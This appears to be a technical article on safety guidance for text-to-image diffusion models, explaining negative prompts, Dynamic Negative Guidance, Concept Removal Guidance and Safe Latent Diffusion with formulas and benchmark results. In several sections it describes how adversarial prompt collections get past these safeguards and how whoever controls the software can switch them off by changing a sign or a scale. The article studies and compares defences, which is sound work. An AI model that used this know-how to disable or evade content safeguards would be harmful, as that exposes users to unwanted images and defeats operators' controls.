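# Safety guidance in latent diffusion models: steering image generation away from unwanted content at each denoising step

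## How a latent diffusion model follows a prompt

Safety guidance is a technique for keeping unwanted content, such as nudity or gore, out of the pictures that a text-to-image model makes. The user describes the picture in a prompt, and the model's operator names what it should not contain in a second text. As the software generates the picture, it steers towards the prompt and away from the second text. Most work on the technique concerns latent diffusion models, the best known of which is Stable Diffusion, released with open weights in 2022. Such a model starts from random numbers and removes noise from them in many small steps, and safety guidance changes the calculations in those steps.

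### Adding noise and removing it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the basic recipe. Training begins with a real image, $x_0$. A program picks a step number $t$ between 1 and 1,000 at random and mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, an array of random numbers from the bell curve:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

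The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at $t=1$ to almost 0 at $t=1000$, so $x_t$ is nearly pure noise when $t$ is high. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate of $\epsilon$, called the noise prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between this prediction and the noise that the program added. To separate the noise from the picture, the network has to learn a good deal about how pictures look.

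Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the program that controls the loop, starts from pure noise at $t=1000$ and repeats

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,e(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $e(x_t,t)$ is the noise prediction, $\alpha_t$ is the ratio $\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, and $\sigma_t z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. Each application of the formula is one denoising step. Because $t$ counts down, the early steps are the noisy ones.

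Removing all the noise at once would produce a blur. The denoiser with the smallest squared error returns the average of all the clean images that could lie under the noise, a result restated in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). At the start, almost any image could lie under it. So the sampler removes a fraction of the noise, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeats. The blurry average is still useful as a preview. Solving the first equation for $x_0$, with the predicted noise in place of $\epsilon$, gives an estimate of the finished image at any step.

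### The compressed latent

Early diffusion models did all this on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the strongest ones took 150 to 1,000 GPU days. Much of that computation was wasted, because most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that nobody perceives. To avoid this waste, they first trained an encoder, which compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the array back into an image that looks the same. Then they trained the diffusion model only on these small arrays, each of which is called a latent and written $z$.

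The amount of compression matters. If each side of the image shrinks by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with a few numbers in each. Rombach and colleagues tried factors from 1 (plain pixels) to 32. Training was slow at 1 and 2, and at 32 the latent had lost too much for good images; factors from 4 to 16 struck a good balance. After two million training steps the model at factor 8 had an FID 38 points better than the pixel model. (FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better.)

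To generate an image, the sampler fills a latent with noise, runs the denoising steps on it, and then passes the result through the decoder once. No picture exists until the decoder runs, so a safeguard that acts during denoising has to work with the noisy latent. An ordinary image classifier can't process a noisy latent, but the diffusion model's own network can, which makes it the obvious choice for guiding the correction.

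### How text enters the noise prediction

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. Together, these vectors form the text embedding. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

The embedding reaches the denoising network through layers of cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

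The network computes a query $Q$ for each position in the latent, and a key $K$ and a value $V$ for each token of the text. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each position matches each token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the scores from growing too large. For each position, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. A patch of the latent that is turning into a dog can therefore draw mostly on the token "dog".

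The noise prediction depends on the latent, the denoising step and the text, so the same network gives a different prediction when only the text changes. Here $e_p$ is the prediction with the user's prompt, $e_0$ is the prediction with an empty text, and $e_s$ is the prediction with a safety concept, the text that names the content to avoid.

### Noise predictions as directions

These predictions have a second meaning, on which all of safety guidance rests. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, state it as

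$$e(z_t) \approx -\sigma_t \nabla \log P(z_t)$$

where $\sigma_t$ now stands for the amount of noise in the latent and $P(z_t)$ for the probability of meeting that noisy latent. The gradient $\nabla \log P$ is the direction in which a small change to the latent raises its log probability fastest. A noise prediction is therefore, up to a negative factor, the gradient of the log probability of the noisy latent. It points downhill, towards less plausible latents, and the sampler goes uphill by subtracting it.

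With a text $c$ as condition the same holds for $P(z_t \mid c)$. Subtracting one prediction from the other and applying Bayes' rule gives

$$e_c - e_0 \approx -\sigma_t \nabla \log \frac{P(z_t \mid c)}{P(z_t)} = -\sigma_t \nabla \log P(c \mid z_t)$$

The last term is the gradient of a classifier that rates how well the text $c$ fits the latent. The diffusion model defines this classifier implicitly for any text, so it needs no separate training. The sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so adding a multiple of $e_c - e_0$ to the prediction moves the latent towards $c$, and subtracting a multiple moves it away. For a safety concept $s$, the concept direction is $e_s - e_0$, and adding it to the noise prediction moves the latent towards the unwanted content. This direction depends on the current latent, so the sampler has to recompute it at each step.

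Ho and Salimans warn that the output of an unconstrained network need not be the exact gradient of any function, and that inverting a generative model with Bayes' rule does not guarantee a good classifier. Both problems apply to safety guidance, which can steer an image away from "violence" only as well as the model has learned what violence looks like.

Many newer models predict a velocity, the difference between noise and clean latent, instead of predicting noise as older ones do. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (Xiao, Yariv and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach, flow matching, as increasingly common. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) gives the formula that recovers the gradient from the velocity $v$, which implies that the noise prediction is $e = z_t + (1-t)v$, with $t$ now running from 1 (noise) to 0 (image). The difference between two velocities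 is therefore a positive multiple of the difference between two noise predictions, and serves equally well as a direction.

### Classifier-free guidance

A sampler that uses $e_p$ alone tends to give mediocre images that follow the prompt loosely. An earlier remedy, classifier guidance, added the gradient of a separate image classifier, which developers had to train on noisy images. Ho and Salimans replaced it with the implicit classifier just derived. During training, they swapped the condition for an empty one in a random fraction of examples, so a single network learned to produce both $e_p$ and $e_0$.

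The aim is to sample latents in proportion to $P(z_t)\,P(c \mid z_t)^s$, where $c$ is the prompt. The exponent $s$ makes a good fit with the prompt count for more than it otherwise would. The gradient of the logarithm of this product is

$$\nabla \log P(z_t) + s\,\nabla \log P(c \mid z_t)$$

and multiplying by $-\sigma_t$ turns each gradient back into noise predictions:

$$e = e_0 + s(e_p - e_0)$$

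This is classifier-free guidance, in which the sampler uses $e$ in place of the plain prediction. Here $e_0$ reflects what is plausible in any image, $e_p - e_0$ is the direction towards the prompt, and $s$ is the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)e_p - we_0$, with $s = 1+w$.

For a single element of the latent with $e_0 = 0.10$, $e_p = 0.30$ and $s = 7.5$, the difference $e_p - e_0$ is 0.20. Multiplying it by the scale gives 1.50, and adding $e_0$ gives a guided value of 1.60. With $s = 0$ the result would be 0.10 and the prompt would have no effect. With $s = 1$ it would be 0.30, the plain prediction for the prompt, and the guided value at $s = 7.5$ is more than five times that. The sampler does this calculation for every element at every step, which requires running the network twice per step.

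The gain is large even at low scales. On captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, Rombach and colleagues reduced the FID of their text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63 with $s = 1.5$. High scales make the samples less varied, and *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) gives 20 as the usual upper limit. According to the overview *Generative Models* (2026), OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method. A safeguard built from differences of noise predictions can therefore be added to a formula that these samplers already compute.

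### Composition first, detail later

Ho and colleagues looked at the previews along a denoising run and found that "large scale image features appear first and details appear last". Any image is a sum of patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine grain, and Xiao and colleagues note that a pattern ten times finer carries 100 to 1,000 times less power. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, so at an early step it completely hides the fine patterns while the broad ones already show through, and the network can settle only the broad ones. Xiao and colleagues found a similar fall-off in power in the latents of current image and video models. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes that coarse patterns usually determine layout and overall meaning, and fine ones texture, sharp edges and legible lettering.

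The layout settles quickly. Yu and Lu used CLIP to score how well the preview at each step matched the prompt. The score climbs steeply and then flattens, with the bend at 11% of the run for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports somewhat later figures, 20 to 30% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5, but it measures when outlines inside the network stop changing. Pan and colleagues compared pixels with three kinds of latent and found that an object's class, outline and edges emerge in a different order in each. "Composition first" is therefore a good rule, but whether a model settles what an object is before where it goes depends on the encoder.

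Safety guidance applied in the first denoising steps can replace an unwanted figure, but it may replace the rest of the scene too. If it is applied only in the last steps, the scene stays the same, but the guidance can do little more than make small changes to the image.

### Why harmless prompts can give unwanted images

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.32 billion images with English captions. The collection is part of LAION-5B, whose makers gathered image links from a public web crawl and used the alternative text written by website authors as captions, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025). An automatic detector marked 3% of the images as not safe for work. The dataset's makers kept these images but tagged them so that users could filter them out (*LAION-5B*, 2022), which Stable Diffusion's developers did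 not do. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) also cites earlier work that found malign stereotypes as well as pornography in a smaller predecessor of the collection.

Schramowski and colleagues looked up the 100 training images closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found that 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. They then used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each country from prompts of the same form. A nudity detector flagged more than 75% of the images for Japan and 35% on average. The prompts don't ask for nudity, but the model had learned which pictures tend to accompany which words on the web, and a high guidance scale strengthens these associations. The prompts produce nudity so reliably that *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) still uses them as a test.

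They are also a hand-picked case, so they don't show that ordinary prompts often produce unwanted content. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model several times, varying the share of unsafe images in the data. On a test set of mostly adversarial prompts, written to draw out unwanted content, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 26.4% when they made up 9.6% of the data. On the 1,000 safe prompts, it stayed near 1%. However, the main training images were synthetic and many had machine-written captions, so the experiment may understate how often careless web captions lead a model to produce unsafe images from safe prompts.

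The 16.6% figure is more troubling. Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the clean data set, removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged, and still got 13.6%. They suspect that the model combines individually safe elements into unsafe scenes. If they are right, even thorough data cleaning will not be enough to prevent unsafe images.

### Where a safeguard can act

Surveys of the field divide safeguards slightly differently, with *When Safety Collides* (2026) using three groups and *AEGIS* (2026) using four. Together they cover five places where a safeguard can be applied.

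- In the training data, developers can remove unwanted images, but for a finished model this means starting again, which *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) puts at over 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion.
- At the prompt, software can refuse or rewrite the user's text, or alter its embedding before the network receives it.
- In the weights, developers can fine-tune the finished network until it no longer produces a given concept, though *When Safety Collides* warns that this may degrade harmless images too.
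- During denoising, the sampler can steer the latent away from a safety concept, as Safe Latent Diffusion does, and since the weights stay as they are the method is training-free.
- On the finished image, a classifier such as Stable Diffusion's safety checker can inspect the picture and withhold it.

Friedrich and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove safeguards that act only while the model runs. They consider changes made in training more durable, but these can weaken too. When they fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of entirely safe images, its share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

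## Negative prompts with fixed and estimated weights

Asking an image model to leave something out often has the opposite effect. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) report in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* that prompting Stable Diffusion for a gentleman "without a mustache" almost guarantees a mustache, because the text encoder handles negation badly. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney therefore accept a second text, the negative prompt, where the user would enter "a mustache". In the simplest kind of safety guidance, the operator enters a safety concept as the negative prompt.

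### Three formulas under one name

In the standard version, the sampler puts $e_s$ where classifier-free guidance has $e_0$:

$$e = e_s + s(e_p - e_s)$$

The earlier example had $e_0 = 0.10$, $e_p = 0.30$ and $s = 7.5$, which gave a guided value of 1.60. If $e_s = 0.35$, the guided value with the negative prompt is $0.35 + 7.5 \times (0.30 - 0.35) = -0.025$. The concept text would have raised this element slightly more than the prompt does, and that small difference cancels the whole rise. The sampler still runs the network only twice per step, so the safeguard adds no time.

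The same formula can be rearranged as

$$e = e_0 + s(e_p - e_0) - (s-1)(e_s - e_0)$$

which is ordinary classifier-free guidance minus 6.5 times the concept direction ($1.60 - 6.5 \times 0.25 = -0.025$). Nobody picked 6.5 as a safe amount. It follows from the guidance scale, which people usually set for the look of the image.

*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "negative prompting" for a different formula, $e_p - \lambda(e_s - e_0)$, which subtracts a weighted concept direction from the prompt's prediction. The operator can set the weight $\lambda$ independently of the guidance scale, but the sampler needs all three predictions. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives 0.05 in the example.

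A third version, $e_0 + s(e_p - e_s)$, keeps the prediction for the empty text as the starting point. It subtracts 7.5 concept directions where the standard formula subtracts 6.5, and gives -0.275. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) shows that this change matters under attack. An adversarial prompt can avoid every forbidden word and still make $e_p$ nearly equal to $e_s$. Since $e_p - e_s$ is then close to zero, the standard formula gives approximately $e_s$, the prediction for the content the sampler should avoid, while the third version gives approximately $e_0$, which favours no content in particular.

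Jain and colleagues found that the distance between $e_p$ and $e_s$ during generation fell below 1.0 with a probability of 39% for adversarial prompts and 10% for harmless ones. They then tested both formulas on Ring-A-Bell, a collection of adversarial prompts found by evolutionary search, and counted the images that a nudity detector flagged. Unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 85% to 94% of the prompts, depending on the version of the collection. The standard negative prompt cut this to between 18% and 35%, and the third formula to between 4% and 12%, with almost no change in FID.

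The full method, TraSCE, also nudges the latent when $e_p$ and $e_s$ are already close. This brings them closer still, so that the prompt loses its influence and only $e_0$ remains. TraSCE reduced the rate to 2% or less, but each image took 14.3 seconds, compared with 5.5 for a standard negative prompt.

Timing is another problem. *VSF* (2025) cites earlier work in which a negative prompt applied in the first steps could induce the unwanted concept. Applying the prompt later was effective in that work, but by then the composition may already be fixed.

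### What a fixed weight gets wrong

If an operator adds a safety concept to every request, most of those requests will not have needed it. With a fixed weight, the sampler corrects harmless images, such as landscapes, as readily as it corrects nudes. Koulischer and colleagues show this with a prompt for a medieval feast and the negative prompt "Kids playing football". There was no football to remove, but the guidance removed all the people from one of the pictures, probably because of the word "kids".

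The concept direction changes with the latent, and in simple cases it is larger when the concept is absent than when it is present. A fixed weight then applies the strongest correction where the least is needed. To see why, let $p$ be the probability that the current latent shows the concept. The concept direction is proportional to the gradient of $\log p$. Where the latent plainly shows the concept, $p$ is close to 1 and small changes to the latent hardly affect it, so the gradient is close to zero. Far from the concept, $p$ is tiny and its logarithm can change steeply.

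Subtracting a fixed multiple $\lambda$ of the concept direction from $e_0$ amounts to sampling in proportion to $P(z_t)/p^\lambda$. This expression grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so sampling favors latents that are as unlike the concept as possible, although the operator only wanted the concept to be absent.

In *Signed Rectified Flow*, Liao, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a toy test with clusters of wanted and unwanted points in a plane. A weak fixed weight left samples near the unwanted clusters, and a strong one pushed them into regions where wanted points were also rare. No setting reliably separated wanted from unwanted points. Koulischer and colleagues found a similar failure in one dimension, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from it. Real images don't form a few well-separated clusters, and negative prompts do work in practice.

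### The weight that "not the concept" calls for

What the operator wants is a sample from the images that don't show the concept. By Bayes' rule, their noisy latents have a probability proportional to $P(z_t)(1-p)$. The gradient of the logarithm is

$$\nabla \log P(z_t) + \nabla \log(1-p)$$

The first term corresponds to $e_0$, as before. For the second, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \log(1-p) = -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla \log p$$

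since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. In terms of noise predictions, the result is

$$e = e_0 - \frac{p}{1-p}\,(e_s - e_0)$$

The guidance direction is the same as for a negative prompt, but the weight is now the odds that the latent shows the unwanted concept, which must be recomputed at each step.

| Probability $p$ | Weight $p/(1-p)$ | Weight if the estimate of $p$ is 0.005 too high |
|---|---|---|
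| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0152 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.53 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 199 |

At $p = 0.01$, the correction is about a hundredth of the concept direction, so an image of a landscape barely changes. At $p = 0.99$, the correction is almost ten thousand times larger than at $p = 0.01$. In the one-dimensional test, where $p$ can be calculated exactly, Koulischer and colleagues found that guidance with this weight matched ordinary guidance towards the wanted points.

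### Estimating the probability during denoising

For real images, $p$ is unknown, and training a classifier to estimate it from noisy latents would lose the convenience of a training-free method. Dynamic Negative Guidance (Koulischer et al.) instead estimates $p$ from the noise predictions the sampler has already made.

Without its fresh noise, a denoising step would take the latent to one point, $\mu_s$, if the sampler used the prediction with the concept text, and to another, $\mu_0$, if it used the prediction without it. Once the sampler has taken the step, the software checks which point the new latent $z_{t-1}$ is closer to and updates its estimate:

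$$\log p_{t-1} = \log p_t - \frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\left(\lVert z_{t-1}-\mu_s\rVert^2 - \lVert z_{t-1}-\mu_0\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the size of the fresh noise. If the latent landed closer to $\mu_s$ than to $\mu_0$, the step was more likely under the concept text and $p$ rises; otherwise $p$ falls. The new $p$ sets the weight for the next step. The estimate starts from a guess, 0.01 in the Stable Diffusion tests, so the guidance is almost inactive at first.

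The raw update lowers the estimate much faster than it raises it, because a prediction made for eggs can be very wrong about a truck, whereas the general prediction is never far off. Koulischer and colleagues therefore scale the evidence down by a factor called the temperature, usually 0.2 or 0.3, and add a small constant that favours a rise. They also clamp $p$ between a minimum and a maximum. For text-to-image models, they replace $e_0$ with $e_p$ throughout, so the sampler starts from the prompt's prediction and moves away from the concept.

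The main tests of Dynamic Negative Guidance used MNIST and CIFAR10, two collections of small images with ten classes each. The task was to stop a model from generating one class while keeping the other nine in equal shares. At settings that removed nearly all forbidden images, Dynamic Negative Guidance preserved image quality and the balance of classes better than negative prompts or Safe Latent Diffusion did, for all four classes tested in each collection.

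The evidence on Stable Diffusion is thin. Koulischer and colleagues used five prompts, such as an English breakfast, and paired each with a related negative prompt ("Egg, sausage") and an unrelated one ("The view of a skyline"). A good method should change the image when the negative prompt is related and leave it alone when it is unrelated. They used CLIP to measure how similar each guided image was to the original, then subtracted the similarity for the related prompt from the similarity for the unrelated one. The difference averaged 0.052 for their method and 0.007 for negative prompting. However, they tuned the settings separately for each prompt, and they did not check whether the unwanted objects were gone or test any harmful content.

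### The dispute over odds near 1

Choi and colleagues object that the odds are extremely sensitive when $p$ is close to 1. In the last row of the table, an error of 0.005 in $p$ doubles the weight. They also doubt that $p$ is well defined for free text. "Not a truck" has a definite meaning when there are ten classes, but "not nudity" covers every other picture anyone could describe.

Liao and colleagues see the steep rise as an advantage. They subtract an unwanted distribution from a wanted one, and the weight in their formula becomes infinite at the border where the difference reaches zero. If the wanted distribution is that of all images, and the amount subtracted matches the concept's overall frequency, their weight reduces to $p/(1-p)$. They prove, under some smoothness assumptions, that the infinite weight keeps an exact sampler from crossing the border.

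The proof requires the exact ratio of the two distributions and infinitely small steps, and real samplers have neither. Liao and colleagues stop the denominator from getting too small and suggest capping the weight. The odds are the right weight if $p$ is known, but this is little help to a developer who has to estimate $p$.

When Choi and colleagues ran Dynamic Negative Guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the estimate of $p$ never came close to 1, so the weight stayed near zero, and multiplying it by ten didn't help. Only a higher temperature made the method effective. At a temperature of 1.5, it removed much more nudity but also blurred or oversaturated some harmless pictures. Capping the weight at 50 undid some of this damage but raised the nudity rate on one set of adversarial prompts from 14% to 39%.

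### The smallest sufficient correction

Concept Removal Guidance, the alternative that Choi and colleagues propose, does without a probability. It uses a score called concept presence, which compares the prompt's prediction with the other two:

$$C = \frac{k}{2}\left(\lVert e_p-e_0\rVert^2 - \lVert e_p-e_s\rVert^2\right) + H$$

The bracket is large when the prompt has moved the prediction far from $e_0$ and close to $e_s$. The constant $k$ sets how much the current step counts, and $H$ is a weighted sum of the same comparison over earlier steps. Choi and colleagues computed the score over whole denoising runs and found that it correlated strongly with a nudity detector's ratings of the finished images.

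The operator sets a threshold $\tau$. If $C$ is at or below it, the sampler uses $e_p$ unchanged. Otherwise it looks for the prediction closest to $e_p$ whose score is exactly $\tau$. Expanding the squares shows that the score depends linearly on the prediction, so the problem has a direct solution:

$$e = e_p - \omega(e_s - e_0), \qquad \omega = \frac{C-\tau}{k\,\lVert e_s-e_0\rVert^2}$$

For the single element used above, with $k = 16$ and $H = 0$, the bracket is $0.20^2 - 0.05^2 = 0.0375$ and $C$ is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.10, $\omega$ is $0.20/(16 \times 0.0625) = 0.20$. The corrected prediction is $0.30 - 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.25$, and putting 0.25 into the formula for $C$ gives 0.10, as required. (Real thresholds are much higher, since the squares add up over the whole latent.)

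The weight grows in proportion to the excess over the threshold, so a small error in $C$ has the same effect whether the score is high or low. But the formula divides by the squared length of the concept direction, which could cause problems if that direction became very short while $H$ was high.

Choi and colleagues multiply $\omega$ by a further factor, 1.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the method as tested applies nearly twice the smallest correction. Much of the protection depends on this factor. Lowering it to 1.4 raised the share of nude images from 2.6% to 14.1% on one set of adversarial prompts and from 16.4% to 41.7% on another.

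### How well it works

Choi and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four collections of adversarial prompts for nudity. The percentages are the shares of images that a detector flagged. FID here measures the distance between each method's images and the unprotected model's images for 1,000 harmless prompts, so it shows how much each safeguard changes harmless images.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell (one version) | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID | Seconds per image |
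|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 92.6% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – | 3.20 |
| Negative prompt | 21.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.74 | 3.20 |
| TraSCE | 16.8% | 29.1% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 57.11 | 11.59 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.1% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 55.97 | 4.82 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.05 | 4.80 |

Concept Removal Guidance clearly performs best on three of the four collections, and it changes harmless pictures least. It takes 50% longer than a negative prompt because the network runs three times per step.

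There is reason to discount the margin, because the rival methods' figures come from Choi and colleagues' own runs. Their figures for TraSCE are much higher than those in the TraSCE paper, which reported 2.1% on the same version of Ring-A-Bell and 4.0% on P4D. The two teams used different negative prompts and detector thresholds, and perhaps different versions of the method. But Choi and colleagues used a stricter threshold for calling an image nude, which should have made their figures lower.

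Dynamic Negative Guidance was also their own re-implementation, with a changed formula, and the table shows its results at a temperature of 1.5. At 2.0, it averaged 9.2% over the last three collections, close to Concept Removal Guidance's 8.3%, but its FID was 57.25. The advantage of Concept Removal Guidance is therefore more in preserving harmless images than in stopping attacks.

The choice of negative prompt may also have helped. Choi and colleagues chose its words by scoring candidates on images made from P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts, then tested on the same two collections. When they repeated the test with eight keywords from the chatbot Grok, the rate rose to 5.3% on P4D and 27.1% on MMA-Diffusion, but fell slightly on UnlearnDiffAtk, to 4.9%. The result therefore holds without the original words, though some of the margin depends on them.

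On newer models, Concept Removal Guidance still blocks more attacks than a negative prompt, but its advantage in image quality mostly disappears. It let through 6.0% of P4D attacks on both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 20.5% and 13.9% for the negative prompt. Its FID was almost the same as the negative prompt's on both models. The threshold went from 30 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 75 on SDXL and 0 on Stable Diffusion 3, where $k$ also rose from 16 to 1,024, so the method will probably need tuning again for each new model.

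Violence is harder to remove than nudity. On three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts for violent images, Concept Removal Guidance let through 25% to 30%, compared with 35% to 40% for Dynamic Negative Guidance and 63% to 76% for a negative prompt. Jain and colleagues treat such figures only as a rough guide, because violence is loosely defined and the detector is noisy.

These prompt collections all predate Concept Removal Guidance, so none contains attacks designed to defeat it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the method may bypass it.

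## Safe Latent Diffusion: how the correction is computed at each step

Dynamic Negative Guidance and Concept Removal Guidance both compute one weight per denoising step and apply it to the whole latent. Safe Latent Diffusion, an older method by Schramowski and colleagues, computes a separate weight for each number in the latent. Stable Diffusion's latent has 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, so the method computes 16,384 weights per step, which determine whether to correct each number and by how much. Most of an image is usually harmless even when part of it isn't, so correcting only the numbers responsible for the unwanted content should leave the rest alone.

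### One text, a new direction at every step

The text encoder embeds the prompt, the empty text and the safety concept once per image, before denoising begins. At each step, the network makes three noise predictions ($e_p$, $e_0$ and $e_s$) from the current latent, one for each embedding, and the sampler computes the concept direction $e_s - e_0$.

The embedding of the safety concept stays the same at every step, but the concept direction changes with the latent. The sampler therefore does not subtract a fixed "violence" vector each time.

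The concept direction mostly concerns broad shapes at early steps, such as where a body might go, and edges and texture at late steps. The same text also produces different directions for different images at the same step, since adding blood to a battlefield requires different changes from adding it to a kitchen. Each correction changes the latent from which the network computes the next direction, so later corrections depend on earlier ones.

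### The text of the safety concept

Schramowski and colleagues modelled their safety concept on the content policies of image services such as OpenAI's DALL-E. It is a single text of 20 terms, which fall into four groups:

- violence and injury: violence, brutality, cruelty, weapons, blood, harm, suffering, suicide, child abuse
- sex and the body: nudity, sexual, obscene gestures, bodily fluids
- hostility: humiliation, harassment, hate
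- crime: theft, vandalism, drug use, illegal activity

The network makes one prediction for the whole list, so the concept direction is a blend of all 20 terms. In the version for the diffusers library, the text begins with "an image showing", according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Safe Stable Diffusion*. An operator can replace the text with one line of code, and the software returns the active safety concept along with each image. This fits a request by Schramowski and colleagues, who recognised that similar techniques could be used for censorship and urged anyone using theirs to state what it suppresses.

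### Choosing which elements to correct

For each element, the sampler calculates $e_p - e_s$. It corrects the element only if the result is below a threshold $\tau$, which is usually zero or slightly above. The test is meant to find the elements in which the prompt would take the image towards the safety concept. An element that passes receives a scale $m$ between 0 and 1, and an element that fails receives 0:

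$$m = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; s_S\,|e_p - e_s|) & \text{if } e_p - e_s < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $s_S$, the safety guidance scale, is typically in the hundreds or thousands. The correction for the element is $m(e_s - e_0)$, and its magnitude is at most $|e_s - e_0|$.

Schramowski and colleagues printed "max" where this formula has "min", although their text describes clipping the scale to avoid image artifacts. A maximum would instead make the scale at least 1 for every element that passed the test, and with $s_S = 1000$ a difference of 0.05 would give a scale of 50. *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) restates the formula with "min". The code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the Hugging Face software to another machine-learning framework, also caps the scale at 1.

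The pseudo-code in the original paper's appendix repeats the misprint. It is also missing a plus sign in the momentum formula and the leading $e_0$ in the final update, so the actual code is a better starting point for rebuilding the method.

### Momentum and warm-up

Two further parts of the method carry information from one step to the next or delay the correction. The first is momentum, a running average of past corrections that the sampler keeps for every element. With $i$ counting the denoising steps from 0, the full correction at step $i$ is

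$$\gamma_i = m(e_s - e_0) + s_m \nu_i$$

where $\nu_i$ is the running average and $s_m$ sets how much of it to add. The average starts at zero, and after each step the sampler updates it:

$$\nu_{i+1} = \beta_m \nu_i + (1-\beta_m)\gamma_i$$

A high $\beta_m$ makes the average change slowly. If the concept direction pushes an element the same way step after step, the average grows, and so does the correction. If the push keeps changing sign, the contributions largely cancel. Schramowski and colleagues added momentum mainly to remove unwanted content that fills a large part of the image, where small local changes are not enough.

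The warm-up is a number of steps at the start, $\delta$, during which the sampler calculates $\gamma_i$ and updates the average but applies no correction. The prompt alone lays out the scene, and the guidance then revises it. Schramowski and colleagues wanted to keep the composition intact and warned that a strong correction in the first steps could change the image before much of it existed. They recommend 5 to 20 warm-up steps, and never more than half the run. (Later work disputes whether waiting is wise.)

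$\delta$ is a number of warm-up steps, so its effect depends on the total number of steps in the run. Ten warm-up steps are a fifth of a 50-step run and half of a 20-step run.

### The final update

Once the warm-up is over, the sampler subtracts the correction inside the bracket of classifier-free guidance:

$$e = e_0 + s(e_p - e_0 - \gamma_i)$$

It then uses $e$ for the denoising step as usual, so the method only adds one term to the standard formula. Schramowski and colleagues point out that reversing the guidance direction would give a model that produces mainly inappropriate images. In this formula, that only requires changing the minus sign in front of $\gamma_i$ to a plus.

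The guidance scale $s$ multiplies both the prompt's direction and the correction. For an element with $m = 1$ and no momentum, the correction subtracts 7.5 times the concept direction at $s = 7.5$ and 15 times at $s = 15$. Because both terms grow together, a user can't weaken the correction relative to the prompt's direction by raising the guidance scale.

In MindSpore Lab's code, safety guidance runs only if classifier-free guidance does, so setting the guidance scale $s$ to 1 or less turns both off. Anyone who controls the software can also turn off safety guidance alone by setting $s_S$ to 1 or less.

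### Four settings, from Weak to Max

What counts as inappropriate depends on the viewer. Schramowski and colleagues contrast a professional artist with a four-year-old, and they offer four settings of increasing strength:

| Setting | Warm-up steps $\delta$ | Safety guidance scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\tau$ | Momentum scale $s_m$ | Momentum decay $\beta_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
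| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

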